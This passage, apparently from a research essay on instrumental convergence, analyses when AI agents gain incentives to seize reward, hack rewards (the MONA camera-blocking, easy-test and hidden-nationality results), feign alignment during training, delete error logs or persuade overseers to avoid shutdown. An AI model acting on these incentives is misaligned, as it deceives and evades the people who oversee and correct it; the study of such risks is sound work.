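Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, argues that long-term planning is the dangerous property. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives. Suppose a person rewards the agent by pressing a button exactly when a room is tidy. The agent could think it is being rewarded because the room is tidy or because the button is pressed, and both explanations would fit everything it has seen.

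Their argument relies on six assumptions, which Cohen later defended one by one in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them, so it gathers information that is worth more than it costs.
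3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the reward signal itself (the button) instead of what the signal stands for (the tidy room).
4. It can test which hypothesis is right, and the test is cheap. For example, it could get the button pressed while the room is untidy.
5. If nobody could find a theoretical argument that rules something out, then an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably do it.
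6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any contest that it is possible to win.

They conclude from these that the agent would probably take control of its own reward if it could. Cohen said in an interview with the Center for AI Policy that once the agent had set its reward to the maximum, its main remaining incentive would be to reduce the chance that anyone interrupts it. He added that this chance never reaches zero, and that the agent can always lower it further by using more energy.

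Cohen describes an agent that plans over the long term, though none of the six assumptions mentions a long horizon. With a long horizon, the test in the fourth assumption takes up only a small share of the agent's time. Ten steps of experimenting are 1% of a thousand-step horizon but half of a twenty-step one, and Cohen's essay accepts that short-sightedness casts serious doubt on this assumption for that reason. A long horizon also gives the agent a reason to guard its reward for years, which an agent that stops caring about reward after five minutes would not have.

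But a long horizon isn't sufficient either. Several of the assumptions require other kinds of breadth, including human-level hypotheses about the world and a rich range of actions. Cohen makes an exception for an agent that has only seen chessboards. For this agent, "the world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning" is a much simpler theory than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the score. The agent would therefore be strongly biased against the second theory, however many moves ahead it planned.

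Cohen has also described the reverse case, an agent with a broad view of the world but a short horizon. His "Boxed Myopic AI" would talk to a person in a sealed room and care only about the rewards it gets before the conversation ends. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent might understand how its advice would affect the entire world, but those effects would come too late to change its rewards. Cohen thinks this could be built, though he concedes that a sealed room would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

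In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues (2024) turned this concern into a proposal for regulation. They argue that if developers tell an advanced system to maximise its reward and then at some point withhold the reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove humans from the process. They extend the concern from reward-based agents to all "long-term planning agents", described in the Center for AI Policy interview as algorithms designed to produce plans and favour those they expect to best serve a given goal over a long time horizon. They propose that developers should not be allowed to build "sufficiently capable" agents of this kind.

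The reason for a ban instead of a safety test is that a realistic test would have to give the agent a chance to escape human control, which it might take. If the test only simulates that chance, an agent that recognises the simulation has reason to behave well until the test is over. Cohen said that some possible agents of this kind would be "not only benign but magnificent", but he argues that nobody yet knows how to build them.

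The qualifier "sufficiently capable" matters because, on the scale of a game, an ordinary chess engine comes close to fitting the definition. The engine falls outside the proposed ban because it couldn't escape anyone's control. Both the 2022 argument and the proposed ban therefore treat a long horizon as dangerous in systems that already have a broad model and a wide range of actions, which is a narrower claim than saying that long-term planning is dangerous in itself.

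### Goals that outlast the task

An agent that can plan years ahead may have no reason to do so if its goal concerns only the next few hours. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, therefore put more weight on the agent's goals. They are most concerned about "broadly-scoped goals", which apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. This definition combines several kinds of breadth, but their comment on Russell's coffee robot is specifically about time. Survival is useful to the robot only until it has fetched the coffee. An agent with a broadly-scoped goal would have reason to pursue survival and resources for much longer and on a much larger scale.

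The same reasoning applies to resources, as with Gallow's milk-delivery agent. Suppose the trip takes 15 steps on foot, and the agent could spend 10 steps fetching a scooter that halves the travelling time. The milk would then arrive after 17.5 steps instead of 15, so the agent should walk. Gallow grants that the example shows only that some goals give an agent no reason to hoard resources, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is about what agents are likely to do.

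The disagreement is then partly about which goals AI systems will have. Ngo and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a system trained on short errands would have goals limited to short errands. A system could learn a goal that applies more widely than its training did. Their main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English but that also followed them in French. They also cite models that solve longer versions of a problem than those they were trained on. And a goal without a time limit may be simpler to represent than one with a limit, as "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step".

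These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they don't show that it happens. InstructGPT extended its training to another language, not to a longer period of time. Solving longer problems shows that a system's abilities extend, but the system could still care about nothing beyond the current problem. Ngo and colleagues support the same conclusion more directly by arguing that developers may train systems on long tasks such as scientific research or running an organisation. This argument doesn't depend on how far goals generalise, and it has become more relevant as AI agents have become able to complete longer tasks.

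Horizon also affects whether an agent has reason to protect its goals from change, another of Bostrom's convergent means. Ngo and colleagues describe a system in training whose own goal favours one action while its developers reward another. If the system plans only for the present, it takes the action it favours, and training changes it until it no longer does so. If it plans far ahead and understands its situation, it takes the rewarded action until training ends, keeps its goal intact and pursues it afterwards. As with building the equipment, the system gives something up now for more later. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post about short-sighted agents, concludes that limiting an agent's horizon should prevent this kind of deception, but warns that the limit does not make the agent competent. A short-sighted agent might still see someone buy paperclips, wrongly infer that people want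 as many as possible, and act on the mistake.

### Training an agent to be short-sighted

If these arguments are right, shortening an agent's horizon should remove the behaviour even when its abilities and surroundings stay the same. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an experiment close to this in *MONA* (2025). They studied "multi-step reward hacking", in which an agent combines several steps, none of which would work alone, to get a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

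Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest total of present and future reward,

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

A short-sighted agent would maximise only *r*ᵢ, the reward for the current step, so it would be of little use for tasks that need preparation. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) therefore adds a second reward for the same step, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. In the worked example, the agent would learn to build the equipment only if the overseer thought it was a good idea.

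Farquhar and colleagues used Everitt's definition of an instrumental control incentive to prove that an ordinary agent can have such an incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore has no reason to prepare a trick for later, but it still has a reason to make its present action look good to the overseer.

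Of the three experiments, Camera Dropbox shows most clearly how far ahead an agent must plan. On a small grid, the agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can push in two boxes. The second box adds 1 point, so this raises the total score as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

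The MONA experiment varied how many steps ahead the agent was optimised for, while keeping the grid, the available moves and the rewards the same. The fully short-sighted MONA agent left the camera alone and pushed in one box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. This is good evidence that the length of the horizon can by itself determine whether an agent interferes with its monitoring.

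The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so that poor code would pass. It got high scores during training but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training but wrote better code. The setting was somewhat artificial. The model was too good at these problems for training to improve it much, so the researchers had to tell it that it was a "bad programmer".

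In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and both training methods taught the model to avoid those penalties. But under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

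Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, measured the contrast using data the DeepMind team had released for a neural-network version of the grid. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Because the data came from the original team, these figures confirm what the team reported but don't independently replicate it.

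Heath's own experiments used a more realistic overseer, replacing perfect approval with approval from classifiers that had learned from examples which behaviour was intended. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, which seems right, since the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned to push a box into a hole is unlikely to have learned to block a camera first, so the absence of hacking is only weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe.

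Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA has limits. It doesn't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing code that prints the answers the tests expect. It could also prevent an agent from learning a brilliant plan that the overseer doesn't understand. They doubt that it could have produced "Move 37", a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 that experts at first took for a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems. A developer who wants the best performance therefore has a reason to train for longer horizons, even when shorter ones are safer.

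### When speed or certainty counts

One objection is that short tasks can also reward an agent for acquiring resources. Even the milk agent should fetch the scooter if the trip takes 40 steps on foot, because the scooter gets the milk there in 30, including the 10 spent fetching it. The break-even point is again 20 steps. An agent that wants something as soon as possible should still acquire a resource if it saves more time than it takes to get.

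Seeking certainty can have the same effect. Suppose the agent only has to deliver the milk by noon, which is 60 steps away, and the trip takes 15. It can use the other 45 steps to make failure less likely, such as by getting a second carton or finding a way to stop its owner from calling it back. Cohen's point about interruption also applies, because some risk always remains for the agent to reduce.

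A deadline limits which resources are worth acquiring. A factory that takes a year to build can't help an agent deliver milk by noon. A short horizon may still leave the agent some incentive to acquire resources, but only those it can gain and use before the task is over.

This reply works for agents that acquire things slowly, but it weakens as agents become more capable. In the worked example, the horizon must be more than twice the building time, so an agent that can build the equipment in one step instead of ten needs to look only three steps ahead. An agent that could take over a thousand computers in a minute might have reason to do so for a task lasting an hour. Whether a horizon is short enough to be safe therefore depends on how much the agent can do within it. Farquhar and colleagues face the same problem when they choose how large a "step" should be. They advise making it safely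 smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm in one step, but they admit that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system.

### Short-sighted parts in a far-sighted system

Short-sighted decisions can also add up to long-term behaviour. Suppose the agent in the worked example always looks exactly 30 steps ahead, replans at every step, and can double its output as often as it likes. Building once would yield 40 units instead of 30, so it starts to build. When it finishes, it faces the same choice at twice the scale, so it builds again. After 100 steps it has made nothing, but it can produce about a thousand times as much per step as when it started.

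This wouldn't happen with a fixed end point. An agent that cares only about what happens up to step 30 stops building in time to produce something. Cohen's sealed room has such an end point, which makes it a stronger safeguard than a limit on how far ahead the agent looks at any moment.

The parts can also be separate components. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a system that can keep revising its plans and overcoming obstacles over a long period must contain something that steers the world towards particular outcomes. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that systems can achieve long-run goals even when none of their core components wants those goals, and gives corporations and language-model agents as examples. If the commenter is right, a developer can't establish that a system is short-sighted by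 checking the horizon of each component.

Farquhar and colleagues found a small instance of this. In one version of the loan experiment, they replaced the overseer's judgement with a second model that read the summary and made the decision. The second model didn't learn during the experiment, and its score served as the approval for the first model. The first model still optimised for a single step, but it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries because this led the second model to make higher-scoring decisions. Together, the two models carried out the trick that short-sighted training had previously prevented.

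The trick returned because approval now depended on what actually happened. In the original version, the overseer judged whether the summary *seemed* good, so the model had nothing to gain from a hidden signal. A system of short-sighted parts may therefore stay within plans its overseers understand as long as the parts get their foresight from those overseers, but it can come to behave like an ordinary long-horizon agent if they get it from results. At the extreme, if an overseer let every plan run to the end in the real world and calculated approval from the final reward, MONA would be identical to ordinary reinforcement learning.

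Even without such feedback, short-sighted training doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one piece of text at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. MONA removes the reward for learning long-term tricks, but a system could have picked up long-term aims elsewhere, for example from a "character" its developers gave it.

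## What the agent's model of the world must contain

An agent can plan only for events that its world model contains, however far ahead it plans. A chess engine's model covers only the game, so a deeper search never produces a plan that involves the engine's off switch. For this reason, people who think that instrumental convergence depends on planning rather than general intelligence tend to add that the agent needs a "rich" world model.

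To plan against shutdown, an agent needs a few particular facts more than it needs a detailed model of the world. A "rich" world model could mean many things, and one with an enormous amount of detail about ocean currents could contain nothing about off switches. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for several kinds of system, including video generators and learned simulators, and that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

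### A robot and its error log

Suppose a warehouse robot moves 10 crates a day on a ten-day job. Its mistakes go into a log. After the fifth day, an operator will read the log and, with 40% probability, switch the robot off for the rest of the job. The robot can prevent this by spending one of the first five days deleting the log. If it leaves the log alone, it moves 50 crates in the first half and has a 60% chance of moving another 50, for an average of 80. If it deletes the log, it moves 90.

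A robot that plans will choose whichever option its model predicts is better, so its choice depends on what the model contains.

| Contents of the model | Crates if it leaves the log | Crates if it deletes the log | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates and routes | 100 | 90 | Leave it |
| The same, plus a 40% risk of shutdown that nothing affects | 80 | 70 | Leave it |
| The same, but the operator's reading of the log causes the shutdown | 80 | 70 | Leave it |
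| The same, and the robot can delete the log | 80 | 90 | Delete it |
| The same, and a backup robot would take over at 8 crates a day | 96 | 90 | Leave it |

The robot has the same skills, goal and horizon throughout.

An unavoidable risk of shutdown doesn't make the robot defensive. If an agent's model contains a fixed chance *p* of shutdown at every step, whatever the agent does, the agent should multiply its discount factor γ by (1 − *p*). With γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.1, the result is 0.891. The agent will then act as if it were more short-sighted, which gives it less reason to acquire resources.

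If the robot's model includes the cause of the shutdown, the robot can predict when it will be shut down. It could then move the urgent crates first, but it has no reason to delete the log until its model also includes the effect of deleting it. The backup robot matters because the usual argument depends on the premise that the agent's goal will be less well served once the agent stops. If a competent replacement will continue the work, the agent has much less reason to avoid being shut down.

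A planner therefore needs to represent that someone can switch it off, what would cause this, which of its own actions affect that cause, and what would happen afterwards. Its model must also contain the path that creates the incentive in a causal influence diagram. A2C did not need such a model only because it learned by trial and error.

### Carlsmith's three properties

The robot's model is tiny. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a much higher standard, though he too avoids requiring general intelligence. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines the systems that concern him by three properties:

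- *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy.
- *Agentic planning.* The system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

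As a rough test of strategic awareness, Carlsmith asks whether the system's models would let it answer questions about as well as humans can, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. The system must also use these models when it plans.

Existing systems can have one of these properties without the others. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as an agentic planner, but its model covers only the Go board, so it isn't strategically aware. He said the same of the self-driving cars of 2021, which as he understood it combined route planning on a simple map with short-term predictions of traffic. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model an agentic planner, because the model may not have chosen the plan to promote any objective of its own.

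Carlsmith avoids the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) partly because people use it for several different things. He also thinks the usual contrast with "narrow AI" confuses a system's ability to perform many tasks with its ability to learn them. And he doesn't believe a system has to be general to be dangerous. A system very good at hacking could copy itself across many computers, and one very good at science could design a new virus.

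He still sees specialisation as a possible safeguard. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. But he expects some pressure towards generality, because one broad system can be easier to adapt to new work than several specialised ones, and developers may find it cheapest to train a general system first and specialise it later. The specialised systems in this part of his argument are strategically aware by definition, so they have a broad model of the world even though they do only a few things well.

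He also sees short-term objectives as a partial safeguard, but he doubts that developers can rely on them, because people will want AI to do long-term work. Ngo and colleagues have similar doubts for much the same reason.

Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence covers only systems with all three properties. If such a system plans strategically in pursuit of a flawed objective, he expects that by default it will in some circumstances seek power its designers didn't intend it to have. Power would help it achieve the objective, and its model of the world lets it recognise this.

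Advanced capability matters least of the three properties to whether the incentive exists. Carlsmith includes it to pick out systems whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously as a threat to humanity. The warehouse robot lacks advanced capability and would do badly on his test questions, yet it has good reason to delete the log. His conditions are therefore stricter than a single incentive requires, which makes sense given the size of the risk he is examining.

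Strategic awareness also doesn't guarantee that a system will act on what it represents. Carlsmith imagines a system that manages an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. This does harm, but the system isn't trying to gain power or to stop anyone from removing it. He then imagines a strategically aware version that makes elaborate plans to supply that one town but never considers plans that involve seeking power. Training might produce this, since developers would penalise any power-seeking they saw. But Carlsmith calls it "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep passing over useful plans that it could evaluate with its own model.

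### Applying facts to oneself

A model could contain everything in Carlsmith's test questions and still not connect it to the agent itself. Suppose the warehouse robot's model includes the fact that operators switch off robots with bad logs, but not that the robot is one of them. The robot would predict that it will move 100 crates, so it would leave the log alone.

Ngo and colleagues discuss this connection as *situational awareness*, a term they take from Ajeya Cotra. They define it as the skill of identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to the system and its circumstances, and using that knowledge to choose actions. A highly aware system could use knowledge of what it is (a machine learning system running on physical hardware), what its supervisors are looking for, and how other copies of it might be deployed. Ngo and colleagues stress that situational awareness is a matter of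 degree, that researchers can test for it through behaviour, and that it has nothing to do with consciousness.

Ngo and colleagues' evidence is from early language models. A 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as its architecture and training. That shows the model had the facts, but answering a question about oneself is much easier than using the answer, unprompted, in a plan. Ngo and colleagues similarly distinguish between some of their examples, in which the prompt encouraged the model to reason about itself, and their main concern, which is agents that do so without being asked.

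They also argue that ordinary training will reward the skill. A system choosing between two approaches does better if it can predict which one it can carry out, and a system trained to follow requests does better if it understands what people usually want from AI. If so, a developer could unintentionally produce an agent that represents itself.

### How much MuZero leaves out

For an agent trained on a single game, the pressure runs the other way. DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being told the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe how it learns a model of each game and plans with it:

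1. A neural network converts the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state.
2. A second network takes the hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
3. A third network uses each hidden state to predict its value (for example, who will win) and which moves are worth considering.

MuZero plans by applying the second network repeatedly to imagined sequences of moves. In board games it runs 800 of these simulations before each move. It played chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero and Go slightly better, although AlphaZero had the rules from the start.

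MuZero is trained only to predict reward, value and moves more accurately. Its hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the board, so it can leave out anything that doesn't improve those predictions.

Such a model may therefore never represent an off switch. Power cuts aren't part of Go or chess, so information about the power supply wouldn't improve its predictions. But the omission comes from the game, not from MuZero's design. If researchers trained MuZero on the off-switch gridworld, where the interruption cell affects the score, it would presumably have to represent that cell to predict the score well.

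Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact account of what a model can leave out. A planner compares policies by calculating

E[*r* + γ*v*(*s*′)],

which is the expected reward *r* plus the discounted value *v* of the next state *s*′. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in the set. A planner that uses nothing outside the set loses nothing by using the simpler model.

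An agent may need a more detailed model of the world when it is given a new option. For example, the warehouse operator might be at the desk or at lunch. If the planner considers only different ways of moving crates, a model that merges these two states can give the same results as one that separates them. If the engineers add a policy of deleting the log, which works only when nobody is watching, the two states have different values under that policy, and the planner needs a model that separates them.

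As the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models are value equivalent to the true one, until only the true model is left. Grimm and colleagues derive an upper limit on the degrees of freedom a model still has. In a world with 10 states and 3 actions, a model contains 300 transition probabilities. Once the policies cover all three actions, each additional independent value function lowers this limit by 30, so ten functions are enough to determine the model completely.

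An agent that plays a single game needs far less from its model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those MuZero had already followed. MuZero can still play well because its search favours moves for which the model is more accurate. But an agent that had never interfered with its off switch would have to evaluate an unfamiliar policy before trying it. So even if MuZero's hidden state represented the switch, the model's predictions about tampering with it might be too inaccurate for planning.

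### What a general agent has to learn

MuZero has a narrow model, but it also pursues only a narrow range of goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can pursue many goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The paper responds to a long-standing hope in AI research that an agent could become general by learning how to act, without the difficulty of learning how the world works.

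The proof concerns a simplified environment, a Markov decision process without rewards. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees the full current state and can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the dock, then the charger", or a choice between such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues measure the agent's competence with a failure rate δ. For every goal up to some depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

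They then show how to recover the environment's transition probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose a door opens with unknown probability *p* each time a robot pushes it. The researcher offers the robot two ways to succeed over its next 100 pushes:

- turn left first, and then have the door open at most *k* times;
- turn right first, and then have the door open more than *k* times.

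Suppose a robot will try a door 100 times and must first predict how often it will open. It turns right to predict more than *k* times and left to predict *k* times or fewer. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. If it turns right when *k* is 69 and left when *k* is 70, its choices imply that the door opens about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model. Richens and colleagues take this as proof that the agent's policy already contained the information.

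The error in each estimate *p̂* is at most

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If a door opens half the time and the agent always does as well as possible, a depth of 51 guarantees an error of at most 0.1, and a depth of 5,001 guarantees an error of at most 0.01. An agent with a failure rate of 50% needs a depth of 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. So even a rather unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of sub-goals.

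Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. As in the theorem, the error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it has to achieve immediately after its first action, even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. Whether an agent needs an accurate model therefore depends partly on its horizon. It needs one if it has many long-term goals, but may not need a model if it is concerned only with the next step.

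*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that sometimes choose at random. Cifuentes also proves a version that requires competence at far fewer goals. The environment must still be finite, with every state reachable from every other.

These results imply less about shutdown than the word "general" suggests, because it means only that the agent can achieve many goals within one environment. A robot that can visit the cells of a ten-by-ten grid in any order would qualify, and the theorem would guarantee only that it had a model of the grid, which might contain no operator or off switch.

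An agent can also ignore rare events and still satisfy the theorem. If the chance of a shutdown is one in a thousand, a perfectly competent agent with a goal depth of 51 could be off by 0.006 in its estimate, six times the true probability, so its model could treat the shutdown as impossible. The maximum error doesn't fall below one in a thousand until the depth reaches about 2,000.

The theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because an agent that stays off can't get back to any other state. The proof would apply only if there were always some chance that someone would restart the agent.

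An agent with an accurate model isn't necessarily general, either. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could in principle use such a model to find a good policy for any well-defined objective in its environment. Finding that policy can still be too hard. The rules of chess are a perfect model of the game, but nobody can calculate perfect play from them. Richens and colleagues also stress that their proof doesn't establish whether an agent uses its model to plan.

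### Three specialised planners

The theorem makes it hard to imagine a general agent with a poor model of the world, but a specialised agent could still have a rich one. Three hypothetical systems combine specialisation with a rich model to different degrees.

| | Theorem prover | Logistics planner | Military campaign planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Mathematics | Shipping and its contracts | Many skills, all applied to war |
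| Model scope | Proof steps, time left, chance of getting more | Ports, ships, prices, contracts | Terrain, supplies, allies, the enemy, its own side |
| Action scope | Proof steps and a request for more time | Bookings, payments, offers | Advice or direct orders |
| Goal scope | One theorem | A year's deliveries | The outcome of a campaign |
| Planning horizon | Hours | Months | Months or years |

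The theorem prover has an incentive to acquire a resource. Suppose it has a 30% chance of finding a proof in the time left, and extra computing time would raise this to 60%. An automatic scheduler grants half of all requests, and asking has no downside. Asking therefore raises the prover's chance of success to 45%. To work this out, the prover must estimate how often the scheduler grants requests, but it doesn't need to know what a computer is. Without a model of the computers or a way to reach them, it cannot plan a break-in.

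A small change could give the prover a reason to influence people. If a human administrator reads a written justification for each request, and the prover's model includes which justifications tend to succeed, then the prover has an incentive to write persuasive ones, whether or not they are true. For this, it needs to model one decision by one person, and nothing else about people.

The logistics planner has a much larger model, and this model of shipping is enough to give it more ways to gain resources and a modest form of influence. When a shortage is coming, it has reason to reserve berths and ships before its competitors do. It might also give more business to one port so that the port's managers put its cargo first.

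A single contract could determine whether the planner also has a reason to stay in operation. The company might rent the planner from a supplier, and the rental agreement might sit in the same database as thousands of freight contracts. The planner would have reason to get the agreement renewed only if its model connected the agreement to its own operation, and its operation to later deliveries. If the company would otherwise switch to an equally good planner, the planner would gain nothing from renewal, as with the backup robot.

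For the campaign planner, this connection is hard to avoid. Armies try to destroy each other's headquarters and cut their communications, so a good model of a campaign includes the possible loss of the planner's own computers, and protecting them from the enemy is part of its job. If the model also includes a sceptical general on the planner's own side as a possible cause of that loss, the planner has a similar incentive to guard against the general. Limiting the planner to advice wouldn't necessarily remove this incentive, because it could still recommend spreading its hardware over several bases, which would also make it harder for its own side to switch off.

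This planner comes closest to Carlsmith's description. Military strategy is one of his examples of an advanced capability, and a strategist has to represent what follows from gaining or losing power. The planner might still be unable to write software, treat a patient or prove a theorem.

### Whether such a model is already general

A sceptic could reply that the campaign planner isn't really narrow. To predict how a government will respond to a ceasefire offer, it needs to understand language, economics, history and deception. People and institutions deal with almost everything, so a model of them and the computers they use has to cover almost everything too. Such a model seems to require the reasoning, memory and planning that Ngo and colleagues include in their definition of AGI. Much of what the planner had learned would still be useful if engineers gave it a company to run instead of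 an army.

Richens and colleagues' point that an accurate model can be used for any objective supports the sceptic. So does the work on value equivalence, because the more plans a model has to serve, the less it can leave out. On this view, a "narrow system with a rich world model" is a general system with only one task.

But predicting what people do is different from being able to do it. A hospital manager can predict fairly well how long an operation will take and what will happen if the surgeon is ill, but can't perform the operation. The campaign planner could predict that engineers will restore a power station within a week without being able to repair it. Carlsmith is also wary of inferring what an AI system needs from how humans do a task, because he thinks such inferences have a poor record. He notes that people might have expected driving to require much more understanding of the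 situation than self-driving cars turned out to have.

The sceptic's argument is stronger when people respond to what the agent does. If the operator keeps a second copy of the log, the warehouse robot's model fails, and the robot loses a day deleting the first copy and may still be switched off. The robot could add the second copy to its model, but the operator could then ask a colleague, check the cameras or count the crates. To anticipate all of this, an agent would need to understand people about as well as Carlsmith's test requires. A small model is enough to give an agent an incentive to avoid shutdown and a plan for doing so, but the plan may work only while people behave as the model predicts.

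Whether the separation is realistic also depends on how developers build the model. Engineers who write a model by hand can include the switch and leave out most of human life. A system trained on huge amounts of internet text learns about switches, operators, institutions and AI systems together. Carlsmith observes that this kind of training is badly suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic position, and that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless to its designers.

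Developers can also combine a narrow planner with a broad model. Carlsmith describes an automated chief executive made of several systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. The whole system can be a strategically aware planner even if none of its parts is. The logistics planner could become part of such a system if its engineers let it query a language model about how port managers will react to an offer. Its own knowledge would still cover only shipping, but if it could also query the model about how its owners would react to a missed delivery, it would have most of what it needs to plan against being replaced.

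## What the power-seeking theorems assume

Each worked example so far began with one goal, such as moving crates or delivering milk. But instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of goals, and no number of examples can show that it holds across that range, so several researchers have looked for a mathematical proof. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) contains the best-known one, and most later theorems build on it.

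The theorems assume a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions but no specified rewards, so the goal can vary while the environment stays fixed.

Every policy in such an environment has a *visit distribution*, which lists how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits counting for less. If γ is 0.9 and the agent stays in one state forever, the entry for that state is 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) and every other entry is 0. The policy's value is the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward for that state. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore formalizes the everyday idea of having options.

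Turner and colleagues also define power, which they write in capitals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for the state the agent is already in, *V*(*s*, γ) is the most reward it could get from that state onwards, and E averages over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts the current reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has high POWER if an agent with a randomly chosen goal could do well from there.

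"Most" reward functions also has a technical meaning. Suppose three states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign these rewards to the states, called permutations. An action is best for most reward functions if, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many permutations favour the action as count against it. This definition counts permutations without weighting them by probability, and Turner and colleagues point out that some may be likelier than others in practice.

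"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves two main results. The first holds for every discount factor γ. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another (the same pattern of visits, but to different states), the action with more options tends to lead to more POWER and is best for most reward functions. Few environments are regular enough for this result to apply. The second covers many more environments but assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Whichever single state we consider, most reward functions lead such an agent to settle elsewhere. Researchers often model shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave, so an agent that is going to settle elsewhere must never enter it.

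### Shutdown or a room

Suppose an agent faces two doors. One leads to a permanent shutdown state. The other leads to the entrance of a room of *n* states, where the agent can, at each step, stay where it is or move to any other state in the room. Every state, including shutdown, gives a fixed reward for each step the agent spends in it, and these rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Shutdown has a reward because being off might serve some goals well.

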